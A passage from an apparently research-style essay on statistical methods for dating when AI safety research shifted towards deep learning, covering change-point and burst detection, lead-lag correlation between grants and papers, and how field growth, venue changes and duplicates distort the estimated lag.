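More segments always fit at least as well, so the method needs a reason to stop. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) breaks these methods into three parts: a cost that measures how badly a constant level fits a segment, a way of searching through the possible divisions, and a penalty for each extra change. With $m$ changes, after years $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$, the method minimises

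$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(y_{\tau_{i-1}+1},\dots,y_{\tau_i}) + \beta m$$

where $C$ is the cost of a segment and $\beta$ is the penalty.

The usual cost adds up the squared distances between each value and the segment's mean. As *Change Point Detection by Cross-Entropy Maximization* (2020) explains, this assumes that the values vary around their level according to a bell curve with a fixed spread. Yearly shares don't, because a share based on 2,701 papers is noisier than one based on 12,249. For the tracker's data, a better cost comes from the binomial distribution, which describes how many papers out of a known total will be on a topic. If a segment contains $r$ safety papers out of $d$, and $\hat p = r/d$, the cost is

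$$C = -\left[r\ln\hat p + (d-r)\ln(1-\hat p)\right]$$

With eight years there are only 128 possible divisions, and a computer can try them all. A monthly series over 15 years has far too many. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) describes a recursion that finds the best one anyway. Let $F(v)$ be the lowest possible cost for the first $v$ periods. Then

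$$F(v) = \min_{u<v}\left[F(u) + C(y_{u+1},\dots,y_v) + \beta\right]$$

In this recursion, $u$ is the last period before the most recent change. The algorithm works forward through the series, reusing earlier answers. The PELT algorithm, from *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), also drops any $u$ that can no longer be the best choice, which makes it fast enough for very long series.

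An analyst who allows only one change in the tracker's data gets 2024. It divides the series into 2019–2023, with an average share of 0.9%, and 2024–2026, with 6.4%. The next best year, 2025, fits much worse. The result is less clear when the penalty decides how many changes there are:

| Penalty per change | Years in which a new level starts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2024 |
| 30 | 2024, 2026 |
| 10 | 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 |

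With the lowest of these penalties, the method splits a continuing rise into one step per year. A model with a changing slope would suit such a series better. At low penalties, the method can also mistake noise for changes, particularly if the shares vary more from year to year than the binomial model assumes. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) recommends a way to run the method over a range of penalties instead of choosing one in advance. A change that appears at nearly every penalty, as 2024 does here, is a much safer onset date than one that appears only at low penalties.

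### Burst detection

Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, wanted to find periods when a subject suddenly takes up more of a stream of documents, originally a large collection of personal email. A threshold tends to split a long period of activity at short lulls, so Kleinberg used a model that penalizes starting new bursts.

The version for conferences, where papers arrive in batches, has a normal state and a burst state. In batch $t$, $r_t$ of the $d_t$ documents are on the topic. The normal rate $p_0$ is the topic's share of all documents in the whole record, and the burst rate is $p_1 = s\,p_0$, where the analyst chooses $s$. The cost of being in state $i$ for a batch is

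$$\sigma(i,r_t,d_t) = -\ln\left[\binom{d_t}{r_t}p_i^{r_t}(1-p_i)^{d_t-r_t}\right]$$

This cost is low when the state's rate makes the observed number of documents likely. Moving from the normal state to the burst state adds a cost of $\gamma\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of batches and $\gamma$ is usually 1. Moving back adds nothing. The algorithm finds the sequence of states with the lowest total cost, and the onset date is the date of the first batch in the burst state.

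For the tracker, $p_0$ is 2,328 / 55,794, or 4.17%. With $s = 2$, the burst rate is 8.34%, and a year fits the burst state better only if its share is above about 6.03%. The 2025 share was 6.07%, very slightly above that threshold, so the burst begins in 2025. With $s = 3$, it begins in 2026.

No choice of $s$ makes the burst start in 2024, the year with the fastest growth. The normal rate includes the burst, and the large recent years raise it slightly above the share for 2024. If the data had ended in 2024, the normal rate would have been 1.85%, and the burst would have started that year with $s = 2$. The method suits topics that come and go better than it suits a lasting change in what a field works on.

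Kleinberg's results for database conferences also show that vocabulary can produce a burst. The words "data", "base" and "bases" all had bursts starting in 1975, largely because many authors still wrote "database" as two words.

In one test, Kleinberg shuffled the emails among their arrival times to break the connection between text and time. The bursts in the real collection had a total weight of 369,980, compared with an average of 25,141 across 100 shuffled versions. The same test would be useful with any of these rules, because an analyst could shuffle forum posts and check how often the rule finds an equally strong shift in the shuffled posts.

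### From onset dates to a lag

Applied to one series of eight numbers, the rules give dates from 2022 to 2026:

| Rule | Onset date |
|---|---|
| 1% threshold, rounded shares | 2022 |
| 1% threshold, exact shares | 2023 |
| Three times the number of papers in 2022 | 2024 |
| Largest rise in share | 2024 |
| One change point | 2024 |
| Half of the 2026 share | 2025 |
| Burst detection, $s = 2$ | 2025 |
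| Burst detection, $s = 3$ | 2026 |

The range is so wide partly because the rules measure different things. A low threshold marks when a topic first became noticeable, while the halfway rule marks when a large part of the shift was over. For AI safety and deep learning, an analyst studying how quickly anyone responded would want a low threshold, and one studying when the field's work changed would want the fastest growth or a single change point. The best single date for the tracker's series is 2024, which is also the easiest to defend if the question is when the share changed most.

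An analyst comparing two indicators needs to date both by the same rule. Dating grants by a low threshold and papers by the halfway rule would make grants seem to lead even if the two series were identical. Subtracting one date from the other also increases the uncertainty. To estimate it, the analyst can simulate both series repeatedly, subtract the onset dates each time, and report the range of differences.

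Yearly data also make the lag less precise. If grants reach the threshold in 2014 and papers in 2016, the calculated lag is two years, but the real lag could be anywhere from just over one year (December 2014 to January 2016) to almost three (January 2014 to December 2016).

### Correlating two series

Another way to measure a lag is to slide one series along the other until they match. Shi, Nallapati and colleagues (2010) did this in *Who Leads Whom* to find out whether new topics appear first in grants or in papers. They collected about 471,000 abstracts of computer science papers and 17,000 abstracts of successful proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), mostly from 1991 to 2008. They fitted a single 150-topic model to both collections, so that each topic had the same meaning in both.

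For each topic, they calculated its yearly share of the papers and of the grants. They then standardised the two series by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because a topic may be more common in one collection throughout. The match at a shift of $\tau$ years is

$$\text{Corr}(\tau) = \sum_y \hat{l}_{\text{papers}}(y+\tau)\;\hat{l}_{\text{grants}}(y)$$

where $\hat{l}$ is the standardised series. The estimated lag is the $\tau$ that makes this sum largest. A positive value means that papers follow grants, and a negative one means that papers come first.

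Grants led papers on 67 topics, papers led grants on 49, and the two moved together on 34. Papers came two years earlier than grants on security and cryptography, and three years earlier on human–computer interaction. Grants came three years earlier than papers on neural networks.

The overall advantage for grants is weak. If grants and papers had been equally likely to come first in each of the 116 topics where one preceded the other, a split at least as uneven as 67 to 49 would happen about 11% of the time. The order depends on the topic, so an analyst can't assume that grants for neural-network safety work came before the papers.

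Shi and colleagues suggest that the three-year lead on neural networks may mean the NSF had great confidence in the subject. But they also found that neural networks became less popular in both collections over the period, apart from a small second peak. The method matches falls as well as rises, so the lead may partly mean that the NSF lost interest first. The data end four years before AlexNet, so they can't show how anyone responded to it.

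They changed the number of topics and the lags stayed much the same, which is reassuring. They also got very similar results when they measured the distance between the two curves instead of their correlation. This is weaker support, because for standardised series the distance falls almost automatically when the correlation rises.

### Two series that only rise

Cross-correlation works well when a topic rises and falls. Suppose neural networks account for 2, 2, 3, 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2% of grants over eight years, and 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 7, 3 and 1% of papers. The peak in papers comes two years after the peak in grants. Now suppose instead that the share of grants rises by one percentage point every year and the share of papers by half a point. The table gives the ordinary correlation between the overlapping years when papers are shifted back:

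| Shift | Topic that rises and falls | Topic that rises steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | −0.26 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.07 | 1.00 |

In the first case the method finds the right lag. In the second it finds a perfect match at every shift, so it can't identify a lag. With real data, small random variations would determine which shift matched best. Shi and colleagues' sum would tend to favour a shift of zero for such series, because larger shifts leave fewer years to add up.

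The field's turn to deep learning probably looks much more like the second case, because deep learning didn't go away. Two indicators of that turn could correlate strongly whatever the true delay between them was. Subtracting onset dates is therefore a better way to measure the delay, even though it depends on a rule for choosing those dates.

The standard remedy for shared trends is to correlate period-to-period changes instead of levels. For one of its tests, *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (2026) takes the number of papers on a topic and the largest amount of computing power used to train an AI model in each quarter, and converts both to changes in their logarithms, which are roughly growth rates. It then applies a Granger test to check whether past values of one series help to predict the other after allowing for the other's own past, here over the previous two quarters.

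However, the same study estimates the delay between papers and patents from the document counts themselves, comparing them at shifts of up to 40 quarters in either direction. Shared growth could distort that estimate in the way the table shows.

Working with changes has a drawback too, because it removes the trend, which may be most of the information in a yearly series, and leaves mainly noise. Eight yearly values give seven changes, and a shift of two years leaves five pairs to compare. With five pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

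Even that standard is too lenient when the analyst tries several shifts and keeps the best. *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora*, the study of economics topics and citations, tried 21 shifts for each pair of series. For many pairs, the correlation was highest at or near a shift of zero, so neither series clearly came first.

Some careful studies find no reliable lag. *How Does Science Education Research Respond to Sociopolitical Change?* (2026) tested whether topics in Korean research followed outside changes, such as school enrolment and government projects, by one to three years. None of the delayed correlations was significant or clearly stronger than the one with no delay. Research on digital education increased as expected, but not in step with the number of government digital projects. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global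 Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) ran 12 tests of whether one country or region's share of AI papers helped predict another's. Two were significant at first, but neither remained so after correction for the number of tests.

### Preprints and journals

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *A Lead-Lag Analysis of the Topic Evolution Patterns for Preprints and Publications*, used the fastest-growth rule to compare 117,913 astrophysics preprints on arXiv with 166,191 journal papers from 1992 to 2011. They sorted the documents into 50 topics and fitted a smooth curve to each topic's yearly document count. They dated a topic's rise to the year its curve was steepest.

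They report that journals led on 41 topics, which is surprising because authors usually post a preprint before the journal version appears. But seven of the 41 are ties, with a lead of zero years. Journals therefore led on 34 topics, and preprints led on nine.

The growing use of arXiv probably explains much of the rest. The site began taking astrophysics preprints only in 1992, and its growth shifts the steepest part of many preprint curves to a later date.

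Several of the leads are also too long to be plausible delays. In a record of only 20 years, journals led by at least 18 years on sunspots, and preprints led by at least 18 years on dark matter. A lead of this size appears when one curve is steepest at the start of the period and the other at the end. An onset date in the first or last year of a series may therefore mean that the rule has failed.

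Huang and Tian (2024), in *Lead–lag effect of research between conference papers and journal papers*, compared the topics of 19,166 data mining papers from 2015 to 2019, quarter by quarter, and found that journals followed conferences, a more expected result. The strongest effect was at a lag of 2.5 years and involved about a third of the topics. Since 2.5 years is half the period covered, a longer record might give a different figure.

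### Matching documents by their words

Cross-correlation compares how common a topic is in two collections, so it works only if the topic becomes more or less common over time. A later method, from *LeadLag LDA* (2011), compares the documents themselves. It assumes that new ideas bring new words, or new emphasis on old ones, and that a collection is ahead if other collections later resemble it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Exploring Topical Lead-Lag across Corpora*, describe how the calculation works. For each document $a$ in one collection, they find the most similar documents $b$ in the other. They compare word frequencies, giving more weight to words that few documents use, and discard matches below a minimum similarity. In its basic form, the document's lead is the average time difference, weighted by the similarity $w_{ab}$:

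$$\text{lead}(a) = \frac{\sum_b w_{ab}\,(t_b - t_a)}{\sum_b w_{ab}}$$

Suppose a forum post from 2014 has a similarity of 0.6 to a paper from 2016 and 0.2 to one from 2013. The post's lead is (0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1) / 0.8, or 1.25 years. Averaging the leads of all the posts on a topic gives the forum's lead over the papers.

*LeadLag LDA* tested the idea on two collections whose order was already known, and found that in computing, conference papers came before journal articles. This is a better check than Shi and colleagues could make, because they had left this kind of test for future work. The full method adds a topic model to estimate a separate lead for each topic.

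Word matching could suit AI safety well, because a few early posts that use the language of neural networks would count even if they hardly changed the topic's share. But it can make one collection appear to follow another only because more of its documents are recent. If one collection has the same number of documents in each of ten years, and another has all its documents in the last five, the first would appear to lead by 2.5 years even if every document were equally similar to every other, because its documents are older on average. In AI safety, a forum that was active before many researchers used arXiv would have this advantage.

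### Leads that change

Calculating a single lag for a whole period assumes that the delay stayed the same. Liu and colleagues tested this by calculating the lead separately at each point in time, again using NSF grants and academic papers. For most topics within scientific visualisation, the lead switched between grants and papers at least once. On graphics hardware, grants were mostly ahead from 2000 to 2008. Many of those grants paid for equipment, which researchers presumably needed before they could do the work.

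If the leading source changes partway through a period, the average lag can be close to zero even if one source was clearly ahead at every point. For example, if forum posts came two years before papers until 2016 and two years after them from then on, a single estimate of the lag might make the two appear to move together.

In AI safety, the lag between research and grants has quite likely changed over time. Early on, when hardly any funder supported the field, posts and papers had to come before grants. Later, a funder that publishes a call for proposals can be ahead of the research it pays for. An analyst should therefore estimate the lag separately for an early and a late period, if the early one has enough papers.

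### Why a lead doesn't show a cause

In *Jointly Dynamic Topic Model for Recognition of Lead-lag Relationship*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied articles in leading statistics journals and Chinese graduation theses in statistics. The words "sparse" and "dimensional" became common in the theses almost three years after they did in the journals. Students plausibly picked up subjects from the journals, though Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that neither cross-correlation nor a Granger test can fully establish this. Their own model assumes that the journals lead and identifies the topics the two collections share.

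An outside event can also affect both series after different delays. If AlexNet led forum users to write about neural networks within weeks, researchers to publish within a year, and funders to award grants within two years, then posts would lead papers and papers would lead grants, even if none of them influenced the others. A Granger test could still find that posts predict grants, because it would have no data on AlexNet.

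Sometimes one source leads another because its records are created earlier in a project. *The Rise of Large Language Models* measured how quickly older grants produced papers. About half of NSF grants and about two-thirds of grants from the National Institutes of Health took more than two years to produce half of their eventual publications. Grant records would therefore often show a topic about two years before the papers those grants paid for, even if the researchers had chosen the topic long before applying.

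On 83 of the 150 topics Shi and colleagues studied, papers moved at the same time as grants or earlier. Since a new grant takes time to produce papers, NSF money probably didn't start the work on most of those 83 topics. Where grants did lead, as with neural networks, the money may have started the research or only paid for plans that researchers already had.

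## How field growth and changes of venue distort the lag

AI safety grew quickly in the years after AlexNet, and its researchers changed where they published. Either development can move an onset date by several years even if nobody changes topic.

### How fast the field grew

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that the field had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. McAleese's 2025 update raised the figures to about 600 and 500.

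For the update, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find AI safety organisations, then guessed each one's full-time staff from its website, LinkedIn and its published work. An exponential curve fitted to the estimates for 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year in technical staff.

Comparing the headline figures of 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 probably exaggerates growth. That increase would take growth of 26% a year, but the groups on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to about 400 researchers. The 2025 list includes groups that the earlier one missed, and it assumes that every group has always had its present number of staff.

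The assumption of constant staff distorts the early years most. The list gives Google DeepMind 30 researchers and a founding date of 2010, so DeepMind accounts for 30 of the 51 technical researchers for 2012, although it has had a safety team only since 2016. An analyst who classified those 30 by the team's current work would conclude that most of the field worked on neural networks before AlexNet, and the lag would disappear. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on the subject in 2015, and McAleese agreed that the list's figure of about 50 was too high.

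The 2022 version assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. This lowers the early numbers and so raises the estimated growth rate, which a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* quotes as 28% a year.

Both versions also miss people who study AI safety at organisations with a broader purpose. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, raised this objection and added that the Center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The conference tracker's roughly 15-fold rise in safety papers between 2022 and 2025 supports the objection, because a doubling of researchers could hardly explain so large a rise.

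### Counts and shares in a growing field

Suppose researchers in a field publish 100 papers in one year, 20 of them on a certain topic. Some years later they publish 400, with 40 on the topic. The count has doubled, but the share has halved from 20% to 10%. The count shows whether there is more research on the topic than before, but finding out whether the field has shifted towards the topic requires the share, which in this case shows a shift away from it.

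Deep learning's share of AI safety papers is a better measure than the number of papers of how long the field took to turn to deep learning, because the number can rise without any change of direction. In a field that grows by 21% a year, a topic with a constant share has more than three times as many papers after six years. Defining onset as a tripling since 2012 would therefore give an onset date of 2018, and a lag of six years, for a field that had not shifted.

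When a shift does happen, growth can make a count date it too early or too late, depending on the rule. Here is an invented field that grows by about 21% a year and moves to a new topic in 2016:

| Year | All papers | Papers on the topic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 2013 | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| 2014 | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| 2015 | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| 2016 | 220 | 110 | 50% |
| 2017 | 260 | 130 | 50% |
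| 2018 | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 190 | 50% |
| 2020 | 460 | 230 | 50% |

A threshold of 15 papers gives 2014, which shortens the lag by two years. Half of the final count is 115, so applying the halfway rule to the count gives 2017, which lengthens the lag by a year. If the field kept growing at the same rate and the data ran to 2022, applying the rule to the count would give 2019. Applying it to the share gives 2016 in either case.

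### What to divide by

The share of papers on deep learning also depends on which total is used. Dividing the number of safety papers on deep learning by all safety papers shows whether the safety field changed direction, while dividing it by all machine learning papers shows how much machine learning researchers care about this kind of safety work.

Suppose deep learning rises from 10% to 40% of safety papers in four years, while the number of safety papers grows by 21% a year. The number of safety papers on deep learning then increases 8.6-fold. If the number of machine learning papers doubles every two years, a rate that one of McAleese's readers quoted, it increases fourfold over the same period. Safety papers on deep learning then quadruple as a share of safety papers but only about double as a share of all machine learning papers. A rule that requires the share to triple would detect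 the shift among safety papers, but among all machine learning papers it would miss the shift or detect it years later. Dividing by a total that grows faster than the safety field therefore tends to lengthen the lag.

Including policy work in the total can have the same effect. By McAleese's estimates, technical researchers fell from 75% of the field in 2022 (300 of 400) to 55% in 2025 (600 of 1,100). Even if every technical researcher worked on deep learning in both years, deep learning's share of the whole field would have dropped by 20 percentage points.

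A shrinking total shortens the lag. If a forum gets ten posts a month on neural networks while its monthly total falls from 200 posts to 80, their share rises from 5% to 12.5%, crossing a 10% threshold because other people stopped posting. LessWrong had a similar decline in the years when AI safety may have been turning to deep learning.

The choice of database can reverse a measured trend. *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database* (2024) measured the share of articles from the five largest academic publishers. The share rose from 35% in 1980 to 59% in 2021 in Web of Science, a selective index of journals, but fell from 54% in 1997 to 37% in 2021 in Dimensions, which covers many more journals.

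Databases also change what they cover. *Web of Science Core Collection's coverage expansion* (2023) found that between 2001 and 2020 the science index grew by 48%, from about 6,500 to 9,700 titles, while the social science index grew by 128%, from about 3,500 to 8,100. Ignoring any overlap, the social science index went from 35% to 46% of the combined titles. Some of the added journals were new, but the addition of older journals could also increase the share of indexed papers on topics common in social science.

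### Where AI safety researchers published

No venue consistently covers the whole period since AlexNet. LessWrong comes closest. Its beta version opened on 26 February 2009, before anyone had imported the older essays, according to a notice quoted in *Timeline of the rationality community*. The site was losing activity within a few years.

Even the start of this decline depends on the indicator. *The Decline of Discussion* found that the number of posts with a score above zero had been falling since 2011. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* dates the general fall in page views to early 2012. *A Brief History of LessWrong*, by the site's team, describes a steady decline in 2015 and 2016, while LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* places the peak in 2011–13 and the low point in 2016–17.

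Many of LessWrong's writers had gone elsewhere. According to the EA Forum's wiki, around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction and Scott Alexander, another popular contributor, moved most of his writing to a personal blog. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, posted on 27 November, AnnaSalamon (2016) argued that the community was still producing good work but no longer had one place that everyone read. The day before that post, Christiano had linked from LessWrong to an essay on a personal site.

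Some of the theoretical work had moved to a separate forum. MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use. One of the eight articles in the launch notice mentioned machine learning in its title. The forum's welcome post originally ruled out anything that people could not yet "usefully" formalise or model mathematically. After a reader of *New forum for MIRI research* objected that this might exclude early, informal work, the forum's organisers replaced the rule with a broader list of subjects. The new list still centred on theory and MIRI's mission.

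*Welcome, new contributors!* explains that many of the forum's first users came from LessWrong or a closed email group on decision theory. The email group's discussions are missing from public records, so when its members began to post publicly, theoretical work could appear to grow even if they were doing no more of it than before. In a combined series, those extra theoretical posts would lower deep learning's share and lengthen the lag.

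Leaving out personal blogs can also lengthen the lag. Christiano wrote about "AI control" on the publishing site Medium, and the wiki page *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, last updated in February 2016, lists 41 of the posts. In *My recent posts*, a monthly roundup for forum readers, Christiano asked whether to link each post separately. The roundup included an essay that argued for first considering AI with no "unknown unknowns", which in practice meant starting from existing machine learning methods. That essay is good evidence of a turn towards machine learning, but a count of forum posts would record the roundup as one item, and a search of titles would miss the essay.

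The new version of LessWrong opened to the public on 20 September 2017 (Vaniver, 2017, *LW 2.0 open beta live*). Its developers had already imported the old database and, according to *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, would merge in later activity from the old site if veteran users voted to switch. Judging by the comments on *Leaving beta*, the vote had still not happened around March 2018, so people could post on either site for about half a year. An archived copy of only one site may have gaps for those months.

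Activity recovered after the relaunch. The Alignment Forum followed in 2018, and its early contents partly reflect editorial decisions. Its team copied some LessWrong posts into the beta version (*Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*). For the full launch on 29 October, the team arranged new introductory essays with alignment researchers, according to MIRI's announcement. About one essay appeared each day over several weeks, and one of the three series came from MIRI and dealt with agent foundations. A monthly count of posts could therefore show a burst of theory that autumn because of the publishing schedule.

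The forum's members seem to have wanted both kinds of work. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) reports a survey of 34 early users, who rated their interest in new theoretical research at 4.4 out of 5 and in new machine learning research at 4.2. If the forum then published much more theory than machine learning, that was probably because machine learning researchers had other places to publish.

Those other places were mainly arXiv and, later, the large machine learning conferences. *An Alignment Journal* announces a new journal for the field, which could draw some finished work away from all the existing venues.

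### When the mix of venues changes

Combining several venues in one archive gives a longer record, but a gradual change in their mix can look like a shift in research focus. Suppose deep learning always accounts for 10% of forum posts and 80% of arXiv papers, and the archive gradually changes from mostly posts to mostly papers:

| Year | Forum posts in the archive | arXiv papers in the archive | Measured share on deep learning |
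|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80% | 20% | 24% |
| 2015 | 70% | 30% | 31% |
| 2016 | 60% | 40% | 38% |
| 2017 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 2018 | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| 2019 | 30% | 70% | 59% |
| 2020 | 20% | 80% | 66% |

The share for 2014 is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80%, or 24%. By 2020 it has risen to 66%, although neither venue has changed. A threshold of 50% gives an onset date of 2018 and a lag of six years behind AlexNet.

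An analyst can separate real change from changes in the mix. Let $w_v$ be the proportion of the archive that comes from venue $v$, and $s_v$ the topic's share within that venue. The change in the combined share $S$ between two years is

$$\Delta S = \sum_v \bar w_v\,\Delta s_v + \sum_v \bar s_v\,\Delta w_v$$

where a bar means the average of the two years. The first sum is change within the venues, and the second is change in the mix. Here the first sum is zero, because neither venue's share moved. The second is 0.8 × 60 points for arXiv minus 0.1 × 60 points for the forum, which gives 42 points, the entire rise.

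The Google Books corpus, a collection of millions of books that researchers use to track how often people write about a subject, has the same problem on a much larger scale. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) shows that scientific texts became a growing part of the collection during the 1900s, and that the phrases of academic writing became more common along with them. In the 1960s "Figure" overtook "figure", probably because scientific texts capitalize the word when they refer to illustrations. The collection's later set of fiction, which was better filtered, largely avoided the problem.

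A change in the mix of venues can also hide a real shift. Suppose deep learning rises from 10% to 30% of forum posts and from 80% to 90% of arXiv papers, while forum posts grow from 20% to 80% of the combined archive. Deep learning's overall share falls from 66% to 42%, even though its share rose in both venues. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The mix of AI safety records may at times have tilted toward a venue with less deep learning. Alignment Forum posts grew much faster than arXiv preprints from 2017 to 2022, according to a comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* that cites the 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues. Part of that difference came from papers missing from the study's original collection. An analyst who combined the two sources without correcting for this would have given the forum more and more weight, and would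 probably have dated the shift to deep learning too late.

With a fixed threshold, a move towards arXiv generally shortens the measured lag and a move towards forums lengthens it. But a move towards arXiv can lengthen the lag if the shift is dated by the fastest growth. For example, if the field turned to deep learning in 2015 and the archive moved to arXiv in 2019, this method might date the shift to 2019.

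### Separate series or fixed weights

The simplest remedy is to calculate the share within each venue separately. In the invented archive this gives two flat lines, at 10% and 80%, and no shift. But most venues cover only part of the period. The Agent Foundations Forum, for example, has no posts from before late 2014. LessWrong was least active when the evidence matters most, so its monthly shares for that time would be noisy.

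The group of people who write for a venue can also change. In August 2021 the Alignment Forum made it easier for non-members to submit posts, so a later change in its topics might come from new writers. If they wrote more about deep learning than the members did, the forum's focus would appear to shift towards deep learning at that point.

An analyst who wants a single line can give each venue a fixed weight. With equal weights, the invented archive stays at 45% throughout. This works when the venues' shares don't change or change together, but the weights can decide the date when one venue moves before another. Suppose deep learning goes from 20% to 80% of papers in 2014, and from 10% to 50% of forum posts in 2018:

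| Weight on papers | Before 2014 | 2014–2017 | From 2018 | Date by the halfway rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 66% | 74% | 2014 |
| 20% | 12% | 24% | 56% | 2018 |

Neither set of weights is more correct. In this case it is better to report two dates, because people writing papers and people writing posts changed at different times. Fixed weights also work only if every venue exists in every year. An analyst could avoid this problem by grouping all forums together and all papers together, though the mix within each group could still change.

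### Fixed lists of venues and authors

Using the same list of venues throughout seems to avoid the problem for established branches of AI, which have stable conferences. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took this approach, comparing branches of AI using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The approach doesn't suit AI safety, which kept moving to new venues.

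A fixed list of journals can miss work published in newer ones, as a dispute over British science in the 1980s illustrates. A 1984 report had found that Britain's share of papers was falling in a constant set of journals, and a later Royal Society study, described in The Scientist's *Report Sees Decline In British Science*, found an even bleaker picture for 1973 to 1982. In *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, Leydesdorff blames part of the apparent decline on the fixed journal set, which dated from 1973 and so left out newer journals where British scientists were exploring new subjects. Britain's share was not falling in an index that added new journals. Braun, Glänzel and Schubert also found no statistically significant decline in the early 1980s, and complained that the same data could support "extremely inconsistent conclusions".

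In AI safety, a list of venues fixed in 2012 would consist largely of LessWrong. It would miss Christiano's essays on Medium and any later work on deep learning that appeared only on arXiv, so it would probably lengthen the lag. A list fixed today would include the conferences that became important after 2012 but could leave out places where people wrote at the time. Running the analysis with both lists shows how much the choice matters. In *Examining national citation impact by comparing developments*, Schneider, van Leeuwen and colleagues built a fixed set of 3,232 journals that Web of Science had indexed continuously from 1981 to 2014, to compare with the changing set.

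For AI safety, tracking a fixed set of authors works better than tracking a fixed set of venues. If the analyst follows everyone who worked on the subject in 2012, a theorist who leaves LessWrong for a personal blog stays in the data, and the move isn't mistaken for a change of topic.

Such a panel of authors leaves out newcomers. If newcomers brought deep learning into the field, the panel would show a long lag or no shift at all. The analyst also has to find blogs that may have disappeared. In a panel of perhaps 30 people, one person's change of topic would move the share by more than three percentage points. Choosing the panel from people who are prominent today would bias it, because those who stuck with older topics and then left the field would be less likely to be included.

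### Duplicates and influential sources

One piece of work can appear in a combined archive several times, for example as a blog essay, a LessWrong link post and an arXiv paper. Alignment Forum posts are also duplicated, since they all appear on LessWrong.

Counting cross-posts twice can raise or lower a topic's share, depending on which posts are duplicated. Suppose LessWrong has 100 posts in a month, of which 20 are cross-posted from the Alignment Forum and 15 concern neural networks. If ten of those 15 came from the Alignment Forum, counting both sites gives 25 of 120, or 21%, instead of 15%. If none did, it gives 15 of 120, or 12.5%. Because automatic cross-posting began in 2018, double counting could suddenly raise or lower the share that year and make the onset date earlier or later.

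Removing duplicates means comparing titles, authors and text, and deciding which copy to keep. The earliest copy is best for dating a change of interest. If a 2015 essay grew into a 2017 paper, keeping only the paper would lengthen the lag by two years. The paper's date is the right one for dating published research. Matches are often imperfect, because authors may rewrite a post so heavily for publication that it becomes a different piece of work. Software that requires identical titles will miss many duplicates, but software that merges too readily will delete research that isn't duplicated.

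An easy test of the result is to repeat the whole calculation, leaving out one source at a time. In the invented archive, leaving out arXiv gives a constant 10% and leaving out the forum gives a constant 80%. The rise disappears both times, so it must have come from combining the sources.

The test is harder to interpret with real AI safety records, because leaving out LessWrong removes much of the public discussion from before 2015. If the onset date then moves from 2014 to 2017, the earlier date might be an artefact of LessWrong, or LessWrong might be the only source old enough to show a real shift in 2014. The analyst would have to read the 2014 LessWrong posts to find out which.

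## Where the indicators disagree

Tracking forum posts, grants and papers separately stops changes in their mix from distorting the estimated date of a shift, but the separate series may give different dates. The records differ on when AI safety turned to deep learning and on how much of the field's recent work concerns agent foundations or evaluations.

### Dated evidence from 2012 to 2018

There are almost no published counts for the years when AI safety may have been turning to deep learning, so most of the evidence is single events. In the table, "no count" means that nobody seems to have published a count of deep learning items for that record and period.

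| Kind of record | 2012–2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | No count | No count; agent foundations forum opens (March) | No count | No count | No count; Alignment Forum opens (July) |
| Open Philanthropy grants | None on AI safety | $1.2 million towards an open call (August) | $5.5 million for a Berkeley centre | $30 million to OpenAI (March); $2.4 million to a deep learning laboratory (May) | No count |
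| Papers | No count | No count | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June) | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | No count |
| Research agendas | Agent foundations (2014) | Future of Life Institute's priorities | MIRI's machine learning agenda | No count | No count |
| Safety teams and hiring | No count | No count | Google DeepMind's safety team; Dario Amodei joins OpenAI (by August) | No count | No count |

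The closest thing to a count is a chart by Kirchner and colleagues, which tracks the shares of their five groups of posts and papers from about 2015. They concluded that the field began with alignment foundations. That is probably true, but the chart's early years have very few documents each, and some of the oldest posts came from a forum that MIRI had set up for agent foundations.

Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates Open Philanthropy's first AI safety grant to August 2015. The grant added $1,186,000 to a call for proposals from the institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Elon Musk had supplied the rest of the money. The call drew nearly 300 applicants and funded 37 projects, including one at MIRI, on subjects ranging from learning human preferences to controlling autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented"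 among the winners.

The grant records for the 37 projects may understate deep learning researchers' interest in safety in 2015. Open Philanthropy suspected that the application process partly explained the shortage of deep learning projects. Reviewers had advised that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy never discussed the reasons with those applicants, so its explanation is a guess.

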